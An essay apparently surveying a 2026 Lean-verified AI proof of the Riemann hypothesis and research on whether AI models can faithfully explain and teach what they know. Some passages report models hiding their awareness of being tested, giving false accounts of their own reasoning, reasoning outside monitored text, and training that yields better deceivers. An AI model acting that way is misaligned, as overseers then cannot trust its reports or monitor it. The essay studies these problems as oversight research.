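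Other results followed quickly. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026), dated 12 October, kept OpenAI's exact formulas and lowered the limit of 7/8 by varying the argument's parameters. Number fields are systems of numbers made by adding the roots of a polynomial to the ordinary fractions, and each has its own version of ζ, called a Dedekind zeta function. Cureton and Thorner built on OpenAI's methods and used an AI system called AxiomProver to prove that none of these functions has a zero with a real part above 31/32. *Averages of Artin characters and their relation to the Davenport–Heilbronn theorem* (2026) used their theorem to improve its results. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) extended the work to another family of functions.

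The quick appearance of these papers shows that the method was reusable, but it is weaker evidence that people understood it well, since AI helped with several of them. Mathematicians can also use the result without understanding its proof. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) uses only one fact from OpenAI's paper, that no zero of ζ has a real part above 7/8. Its author had not examined the proof or its formalisation, and stated the new theorem as conditional on that fact. The constant Λ is zero exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true, so the bound was obsolete by the end of November.

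### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also proves the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, that all their zeros with real part between 0 and 1 have real part 1/2. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), he posted a Lean archive of 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines, along with a four-page note that does not contain the proof. Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is more Lean code than people have ever written.

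The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. The certification rests on four findings:

- Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in number theory and Lean had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and they all got the same raw proof from it.
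- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
- Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the raw proof.

These findings show that the Riemann hypothesis follows from Lean's three standard axioms. The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that could not run any code, so nothing hidden in the archive could have interfered with them.

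Using a variety of checkers was important because Lean had recently failed. In September the security company Trail of Bits found a bug that made a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear to be checked. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that the bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Alpöge used. Two of the independent checkers, con-leche and con-ron, each come with a formal proof that the checker cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory, as most of mathematics does.

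*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker finished checking the full proof in under half an hour on the day of its release. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports running the same checker on the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the result depends on and finding no errors.

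### Reading code for its meaning

One critic argued that the archive certified only a tautology. The code has a condition that looks as if it should be about geometry, but the version used in the proof is defined as "true", so everything satisfies it.

Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, spent 52 hours compiling the archive to examine this objection. The critic was right that the condition is trivially true but wrong that this invalidates the proof. Schiller gives the example of a certificate with two entries, "true" and 5 = 2 + 3. A proof of 5 = 2 + 3 that uses the second entry is valid, even though the first entry contains no information. Schiller traced everything the theorem depends on and found that the proof passes the empty condition from step to step, but found no step that uses any information from it.

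Schiller distinguishes three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the theorem follows from the axioms, whether the checking programs work properly, and whether the formal statement means what people think it means. The answer to all three can be yes even if some intermediate definitions don't mean what their names suggest. Misleading names therefore don't undermine the certificate, but they make the code hard to learn from. For example, a reader might look for the idea of the proof in a condition called "geometry", which plays no real part in it.

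### The missing paper

Alpöge did not publish a paper that explains the proof in ordinary mathematical language. His note outlines the argument, but Quanta Magazine reported that the outline made no sense to experts in the field. "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization," one of them wrote.

His account of the proof's length also changed. In the note, he mentioned a version of more than 250,000 pages and said it would be inappropriate to post something so unreadable. Three days later, he said that number was a joke (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). He said the real version had 60,000 pages, most of which he thought would turn out to be unnecessary. At 50 pages a day, a mathematician would need more than three years to read it.

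He was right that the proof could be much shorter. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and the readable edition has about 300,000. Rubinstein checked the compact edition with six different kernels, and all accepted it. Most of the original 17 million lines were therefore not needed to prove the theorems. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* stresses that certification came before anyone had a complete account that people could read.

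### Mapping the argument

Rubinstein had begun a guide to the proof before the shorter versions appeared. It covers only the Riemann zeta function and tries to use the language of classical number theory. The first version, from 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality about prime powers and two other estimates. Rubinstein proves the two estimates and reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses that the guide leaves unproved. A reader can see how the argument ends and which steps still need explaining. Rubinstein wrote the guide with the help of three AI systems and calls it a work in progress.

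Others posted notes, outlines and diagrams of the proof's structure, and *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026) lists several of them. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure how much of mathematics the proof draws on. He divided mathematics into 35 fields and assigned each Lean file to one of them. By this measure the proof draws on about 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps connect two different fields. Both figures are higher than those for any of the four other proofs he compared, three of which people had found. The measurements are rough because Zador sorted the files automatically using the names in them, which can mislead. But they fit the early impression that the proof combines existing areas of mathematics rather than inventing a new one.

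The most complete account by early December was *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026), which is about 700 pages long. It follows the readable Lean edition but proves everything from the published literature without relying on the code. Readers can see from its outline where the number 1/2 comes from.

Liu begins with a weighted sum over prime powers up to x and subtracts its expected size. If the remainder is never much larger than 1/√x, no zero has a real part above 1/2. A symmetry of these functions then rules out real parts between 0 and 1/2. The argument allows the remainder to be arbitrarily negative, so Liu needs only an upper bound.

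To get the bound, Liu constructs n vectors in a D-dimensional space, where n is almost as large as D. The vectors come from automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions. A chain of m transformations called theta lifts connects them to the primes. Liu then estimates the volume spanned by the vectors in two different ways.

The first estimate uses analysis. It shows that the logarithm of the volume is at most n(A − mR + L), where R is a rescaled version of the remainder, A is a normalising term and L is an error. A large remainder would therefore make the volume very small. The other estimate uses arithmetic to show that the volume cannot be too small, much as a whole number other than zero cannot be closer to zero than 1. Putting the two together gives

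D(A − 3L) ≤ n(A − mR + L) + 2DI

where I is another error. If n equals D, which is nearly true, everything can be divided by D, the two A's cancel, and what is left is

mR ≤ 4L + 2I

The remainder is at most the errors divided by m. Liu chooses m to be the first power of two that is at least √x, so the chain has 1,024 steps when x is a million. After rescaling, the errors grow more slowly than any fixed power of x. Dividing them by roughly √x gives the bound of about 1/√x that the argument needs. A chain with fewer steps would give a weaker bound, and zeros further from the line could remain.

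Justifying the two estimates takes up most of the 700 pages. The Lean certificate does not cover Liu's text, which is a separate proof. A mistake in the text would not put the theorem in doubt, but it could mislead someone trying to learn the argument. Liu thanks a colleague for pointing out one error. AI systems helped with the drafting and the reasoning, so Tao's worry about polish also applies. The outline treats the six parts of the proof at similar length and gives little hint of which was hardest to find.

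Some evidence already suggests that others can reuse the method. On 29 November, nine days after Alpöge's release, Liu and the company Axiom Math independently released proofs of the corresponding hypothesis for the Dedekind zeta functions of two large classes of number fields. According to Liu, both use the same strategy of comparing determinants built from theta lifts but reach the final result differently. Cureton and Thorner's weaker theorem from October remains useful for number fields outside these classes. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians packed a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

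### Does a proof have to be understood?

The main dispute about the Riemann proof is over whether Alpöge's 17 million lines deserve to be called a proof and how much they achieved. People on any side of it can still accept that the hypothesis is true.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. Their best argument, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, is about trust. Mathematicians value a proof because it gives them a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. "In principle, one can go back and check a proof all by oneself," they write. Nobody can do this with 17 million lines of code, so a mathematician who accepts the result has to trust the checking programs and the people who ran them, much as a patient trusts a laboratory test.

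This argument is weaker than it first appears. As De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge, mathematicians already trust each other's results outside their own specialities, and human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. Anyone with a good computer can also repeat the check, as Schiller did. They must trust a checking program, but it is much shorter than the proof and experts can examine it.

Their point about insight is harder to answer. Tao reaches a similar conclusion without redefining "proof". He suggests that a result should not be published unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and that a verified proof nobody can explain is incomplete. Judging by the experts who could not follow it, Alpöge's note did not meet this standard in November.

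Others treat the question as settled. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof while looking forward to work that would explain its new ideas. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". These all became ordinary theorems once the proof was known to be correct, and would have even if nobody ever understood it. This is the best argument on that side because it shows that a certificate alone can add a great deal to what people know. Yates adds that producing proofs may no longer be what limits mathematics.

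Another problem with De Toffoli and Duede's definition is that if a proof must give insight, the same Lean files could fail to be a proof in November and become one later, when someone explains them. It seems better to say, as Tao does, that the work was unfinished. On 21 November mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true, but they still lacked most of what they had hoped to learn from a proof.

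### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a similar debate 50 years earlier. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They showed that every map must contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries, and that a smallest map needing five colours could contain none of them. The computer did much of the checking.

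In *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, Enayat (2026) recalls how Appel and Haken's proof divided philosophers. Anyone could run the program again, but no one person could realistically read through all the cases. Decades earlier, Ludwig Wittgenstein had argued that people must be able to survey a proof, meaning take it in and reproduce it. Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken's work challenged accepted ideas about what kind of knowledge a proof provides.

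Yehuda Rav's 1999 argument is still a strong reason to want more than a certificate. Rav imagined a machine that could settle any mathematical question. Its owners would know which statements were true, but they would not get the methods, constructions and connections that proofs contain and that mathematicians use on the next problem. Unlike Rav's machine, Alpöge's archive does contain the methods, though it presents them badly, so people can extract them, as Liu and Rubinstein have begun to do.

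The precedent supports both sides. Mathematicians came to accept the four-colour theorem, and later work made them surer of it. In the 1990s another team cut the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier used a proof checker to verify a complete proof. But this greater confidence did not automatically bring understanding. For decades nobody found a proof that a person could check by hand, and even the shorter list needed a computer to check it.

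The Riemann proof may turn out better in this respect. People understood Appel and Haken's strategy from the start, and the rest was a mass of similar cases with no obvious idea to extract. At first, nobody outside Anthropic could describe even the strategy of the Riemann proof. Ten days later, Liu could state it as a comparison between two estimates of the same volume. Those estimates still take hundreds of pages, and number theorists don't yet know how many of those pages contain ideas they can use elsewhere.

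## Asking the model itself to teach

AlphaZero could not explain its moves, so the grandmasters who studied them had to work out the reasons for themselves. A language model can answer questions, rephrase an explanation that did not help and set exercises, so it could do much of a human teacher's job, as long as what it writes about its own knowledge is true.

### Agentic interpretability

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should help a person understand it over a long conversation. The model would keep track of what the learner knows and misunderstands, and use this to choose the next example or quiz. The paper calls this agentic interpretability, in contrast to "inspective" methods such as probes, where researchers study a model that takes no part in the explanation.

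In one of their hypothetical examples, a language model as good at chess as AlphaZero teaches a player a concept labelled "super_chess_37". If the player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play, the model designs puzzles for that weakness. The player can also ask about anything still unclear.

Researchers measure teachability by testing the learner on new inputs after the lesson. The learner predicts how the model's concept applies to each input, and the score is the share of predictions that match the model's own labels.

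Suppose a model has taught someone which answers it rates as good, explaining that it favors flowery language. The learner then judges 20 new answers, of which the model rates 14 as good and 6 as bad. These numbers are invented.

| | Right on the 14 good answers | Right on the 6 bad answers | Right overall | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner before the lesson | 8 | 3 | 55% | 54% |
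| Learner after the lesson | 12 | 4 | 80% | 76% |
| Someone who always guesses "good" | 14 | 0 | 70% | 50% |

The overall score of 80% is less impressive given that always guessing "good" would score 70%. Averaging the two success rates corrects for this, and the learner still improves from 54% to 76%. A fair test would also need a group that saw the same examples without the model's explanations.

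A high score shows that the learner can predict the model, but the model may still have poor taste. If researchers take c from what the model says in conversation, they may learn only that the model describes itself consistently, so it is better to take c from the ratings the model gives in normal use. When nobody can obtain c directly, Kim and colleagues would measure something the learner wants to achieve, such as a higher chess rating.

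They report no experiment. The idea is hard to test because each learner's replies shape the lesson, so no two people get the same one. They suggest using language models as stand-in students during development, which would be cheap, but a model may learn easily from a lesson that would baffle a person.

### New words for machine concepts

A label like "super_chess_37" is deliberately unfamiliar. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people should coin new words for machine concepts because familiar words bring their old meanings with them. For example, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name suggests that the network has the human concept of sentiment, while an invented word would remind people that the network's concept only overlaps with the human one. A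 new word is also short enough to combine with other words, unlike a paragraph of description.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a new word names a concept without explaining it. But people can then use the word to ask the model for examples.

Language models represent each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add a new word to a model's vocabulary and use it in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer". They then train only the new word's embedding until the model's answers fit a set of examples.

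To capture what Google's model Gemma considers a good answer, the researchers had Gemma write several answers to each question and rate them. They then trained the new word on the highest- and lowest-rated answers. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, slightly higher than the 3.2 it gave when they asked for the opposite. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was not "good", Gemma refused on safety grounds, which is consistent with its ratings, since refusals were often among the answers it rated lowest.

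In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a small version of Gemma seven new words for properties such as flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. Each word had 2,100 training examples, none of which described the property. They then asked Gemma a dozen questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini, condensed the replies into a definition.

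To test a definition, they used it in a request in place of the word and measured how far the answers changed:

score = (normal result − new result) / (normal result − result in the training examples)

Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training examples averaged 1.2. A definition that brings the average down to 2.0 closes 40.9 of that 41.7-sentence gap, for a score of 98%. Across the seven properties, the new words averaged 92% and the definitions 83%. This is good evidence that a model can put into words something it has learned only from examples.

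But this test uses a language model to read the definition, and the model may respond to a definition that would mislead a person. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, its suggestions included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

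The definition of the word for wrong answers has a similar problem. It scored 127%, so it produced answers that were even more wrong than the training examples. But its instructions were to use random words, cut sentences short and make spelling mistakes. A reader would not guess that the word just means "incorrect". The researchers could notice this because they had chosen the property. With a machine-unique concept, nobody would know the correct meaning to check the definition against.

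### Turning activations into text

Other methods produce a description directly from a model's activations instead of asking the model about itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model. One learns to turn a list of activations into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but with ordinary text in place of the list of features.

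The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was in a test but did not say so. The team supported its findings with other methods, which was necessary because the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful, or even readable. A description only has to be useful to the second network for the reconstruction, and "lack" shows how different that can be from being useful to a person. A description could also contain a false detail that barely worsens the reconstruction.

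A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, applies a single linear calculation at each layer to find words for the concepts represented there. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved it by sorting activations into groups and mostly ignoring the groups that gave poor readings. The new version revealed more of the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, although the team asks readers to treat such updates as preliminary. Because the lens describes concepts using existing words, it is probably better at following familiar concepts than at revealing new ones.

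Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that turning activations into text is proving workable and that the company already uses monitors based on it. But the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. They are therefore a useful source of hypotheses about what a model knows, but a poor source to learn from directly.

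### Fluent but unfaithful

The main difficulty is that a model's account of itself can be clear, helpful and even correct without faithfully explaining how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one.

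This answer is an excellent arithmetic lesson because the method is correct and works on any sum. But it is a false account of how the model itself adds, and anyone using it to predict which sums the model would get wrong could be badly misled. Kim and colleagues compare models to native speakers, who use grammar fluently but struggle to state its rules.

The reasoning that models write out as they solve problems may also be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A learner who studies this reasoning may miss steps that the model never wrote down.

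Rewarding explanations that people approve of does not solve the problem because, as in eliciting latent knowledge, a false explanation that people believe can earn the same reward as a true one. A model might also mislead people on purpose, and Kim and colleagues accept that agentic interpretability may then be the wrong tool. They suggest questioning such a model while researchers change its activations, since it would have to keep its answers consistent with effects the researchers can see.

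### Solutions that weaker readers can check

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with grade-school math problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A stronger model earned rewards in a helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in an adversarial role for incorrect solutions that it accepted. Over repeated rounds, the verifier learned to catch subtler mistakes, and the stronger model learned to write more clearly in its helpful role.

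People with little time also became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although they had taken no part in the training, whereas training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder to check. But the training that made helpful solutions easier to judge also produced a more skilful deceiver, and people became worse at judging the deliberately misleading solutions. It also relied on known correct answers, which overseers lack for the problems where they most need help. The experiment measured how well people checked solutions, not whether they could solve the next problem themselves.

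### Feeling taught

Learners are poor judges of whether a model has taught them anything. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, randomly assigned 85 students and recent graduates to four versions of a chatbot. The first answered questions in full, as chatbots normally do. The second asked users to explain its answers back in their own words, the third raised counterarguments, and the fourth gave guidance without revealing the solution.

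Everyone spent six to eight minutes using the chatbot to learn an academic concept and 10 to 15 minutes using it to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher graded using a fixed marking scheme.

On the concept, users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 on average but scored 1.90 out of 3. People who had to explain the answers back rated themselves lower, at 4.32, and scored 2.36. Converting both scales to percentages gives a gap between confidence and performance of about 28 points in the first group and 4 in the second. This comparison is rough because a self-rating and a test mark measure different things. The four groups' marks on this task also did not differ significantly.

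The evidence from the puzzle is stronger. Users of the ordinary chatbot averaged 1.40 out of 4, and those who received guidance scored 1.14 standard deviations higher, a large difference (p = 0.002 after correction for multiple comparisons). The other two groups also scored higher than the ordinary chatbot's users, but those differences were not significant after the correction.

Teaching style may not explain all of this. The three teaching versions also gave shorter answers than the ordinary one, and only they offered summaries and quizzes. Nobody tested the participants again later, so the study cannot show how much they remembered. The results are still a good reason not to judge a model's teaching by how satisfied or confident its students are.

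### When the answer key is wrong

Eleftheriou and colleagues could grade their participants because they knew the right answers. Grading is harder when the model outperforms the people who write the answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics. An expert in the right speciality could typically solve one in about a day or less. Every problem had a definite answer that was hard to guess, usually a number.

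GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to write programs, got 49 of the 50 right, for under $3 each on average. It at first appeared to get several more wrong, but when the researchers went back to the experts about these, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every such case.

Anyone who trusted the original key would have marked these correct answers as mistakes. A student taught from it would have learned the errors, and a model trained on it would have earned rewards for repeating them. Other collections have the same problem. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes expert audits that found errors in each of six physics benchmarks. Flaws in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the apparent model errors that the experts examined, and in many cases the model was right and the reference solution was wrong.

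Rechecking only the disagreements can raise a model's score but never lower it, because when an expert and a model make the same mistake, their answers agree and nobody looks again. Two people working separately on a long calculation are unlikely to make the same mistake, but Chandra and colleagues note that some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems.

They graded only final answers, so a score of 49 out of 50 does not show whether a physicist could learn from Astra's working. They also stress that choosing a worthwhile question and turning it into a calculation are separate skills, and that in their experience current systems still need experts for both.

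### Checks that still work

Overseers can still test what a model teaches without a fully trusted answer key. One way is to use the explanation to predict new cases, then check the predictions. The cases should be ones where a rival explanation predicts something else. Suppose the learner in the earlier example suspects that the model really prefers long answers, which also tend to be flowery. Short flowery answers and long plain ones would separate the two explanations, while another 20 typical answers might not.

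Independent derivation settled the disputed physics problems, since the experts could return to their own calculations and find the mistakes. A second AI system may not be independent enough for this. Astra solved 46 of the 50 problems even without web search, and Chandra and colleagues take results like this as a sign that leading models have memorised much of the physics literature. Two models could therefore repeat the same published error. When the result is a mathematical proof, a proof checker can provide the independent check, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis.

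Fewer people may also learn to do such derivations. Chandra and colleagues write that, until recently, some of their problems would have made good first projects for new researchers. Now that a model can produce the result for a few dollars, they think supervisors should assign such problems only if everyone understands that the purpose is to work through them. Overseers who want independent checks in ten years have a reason to keep assigning these problems.

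An experiment is the best check on a claim about the physical world. King points out that nature, unlike a person or a rival AI system, is not trying to deceive the scientist. His robot scientist Adam, which studied yeast genes, chose experiments that would distinguish between competing hypotheses, ran them and revised its confidence in each hypothesis. An overseer can ask a model to propose such an experiment, but someone other than the model should take the measurements, because a model that reports its own results could mislead people.

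Researchers have to experiment on the model to check whether an explanation is also faithful. If the model's explanation for a high rating is the answer's flowery language, they can rewrite the flowery phrases plainly, keep the content and length the same, and see whether the rating falls.
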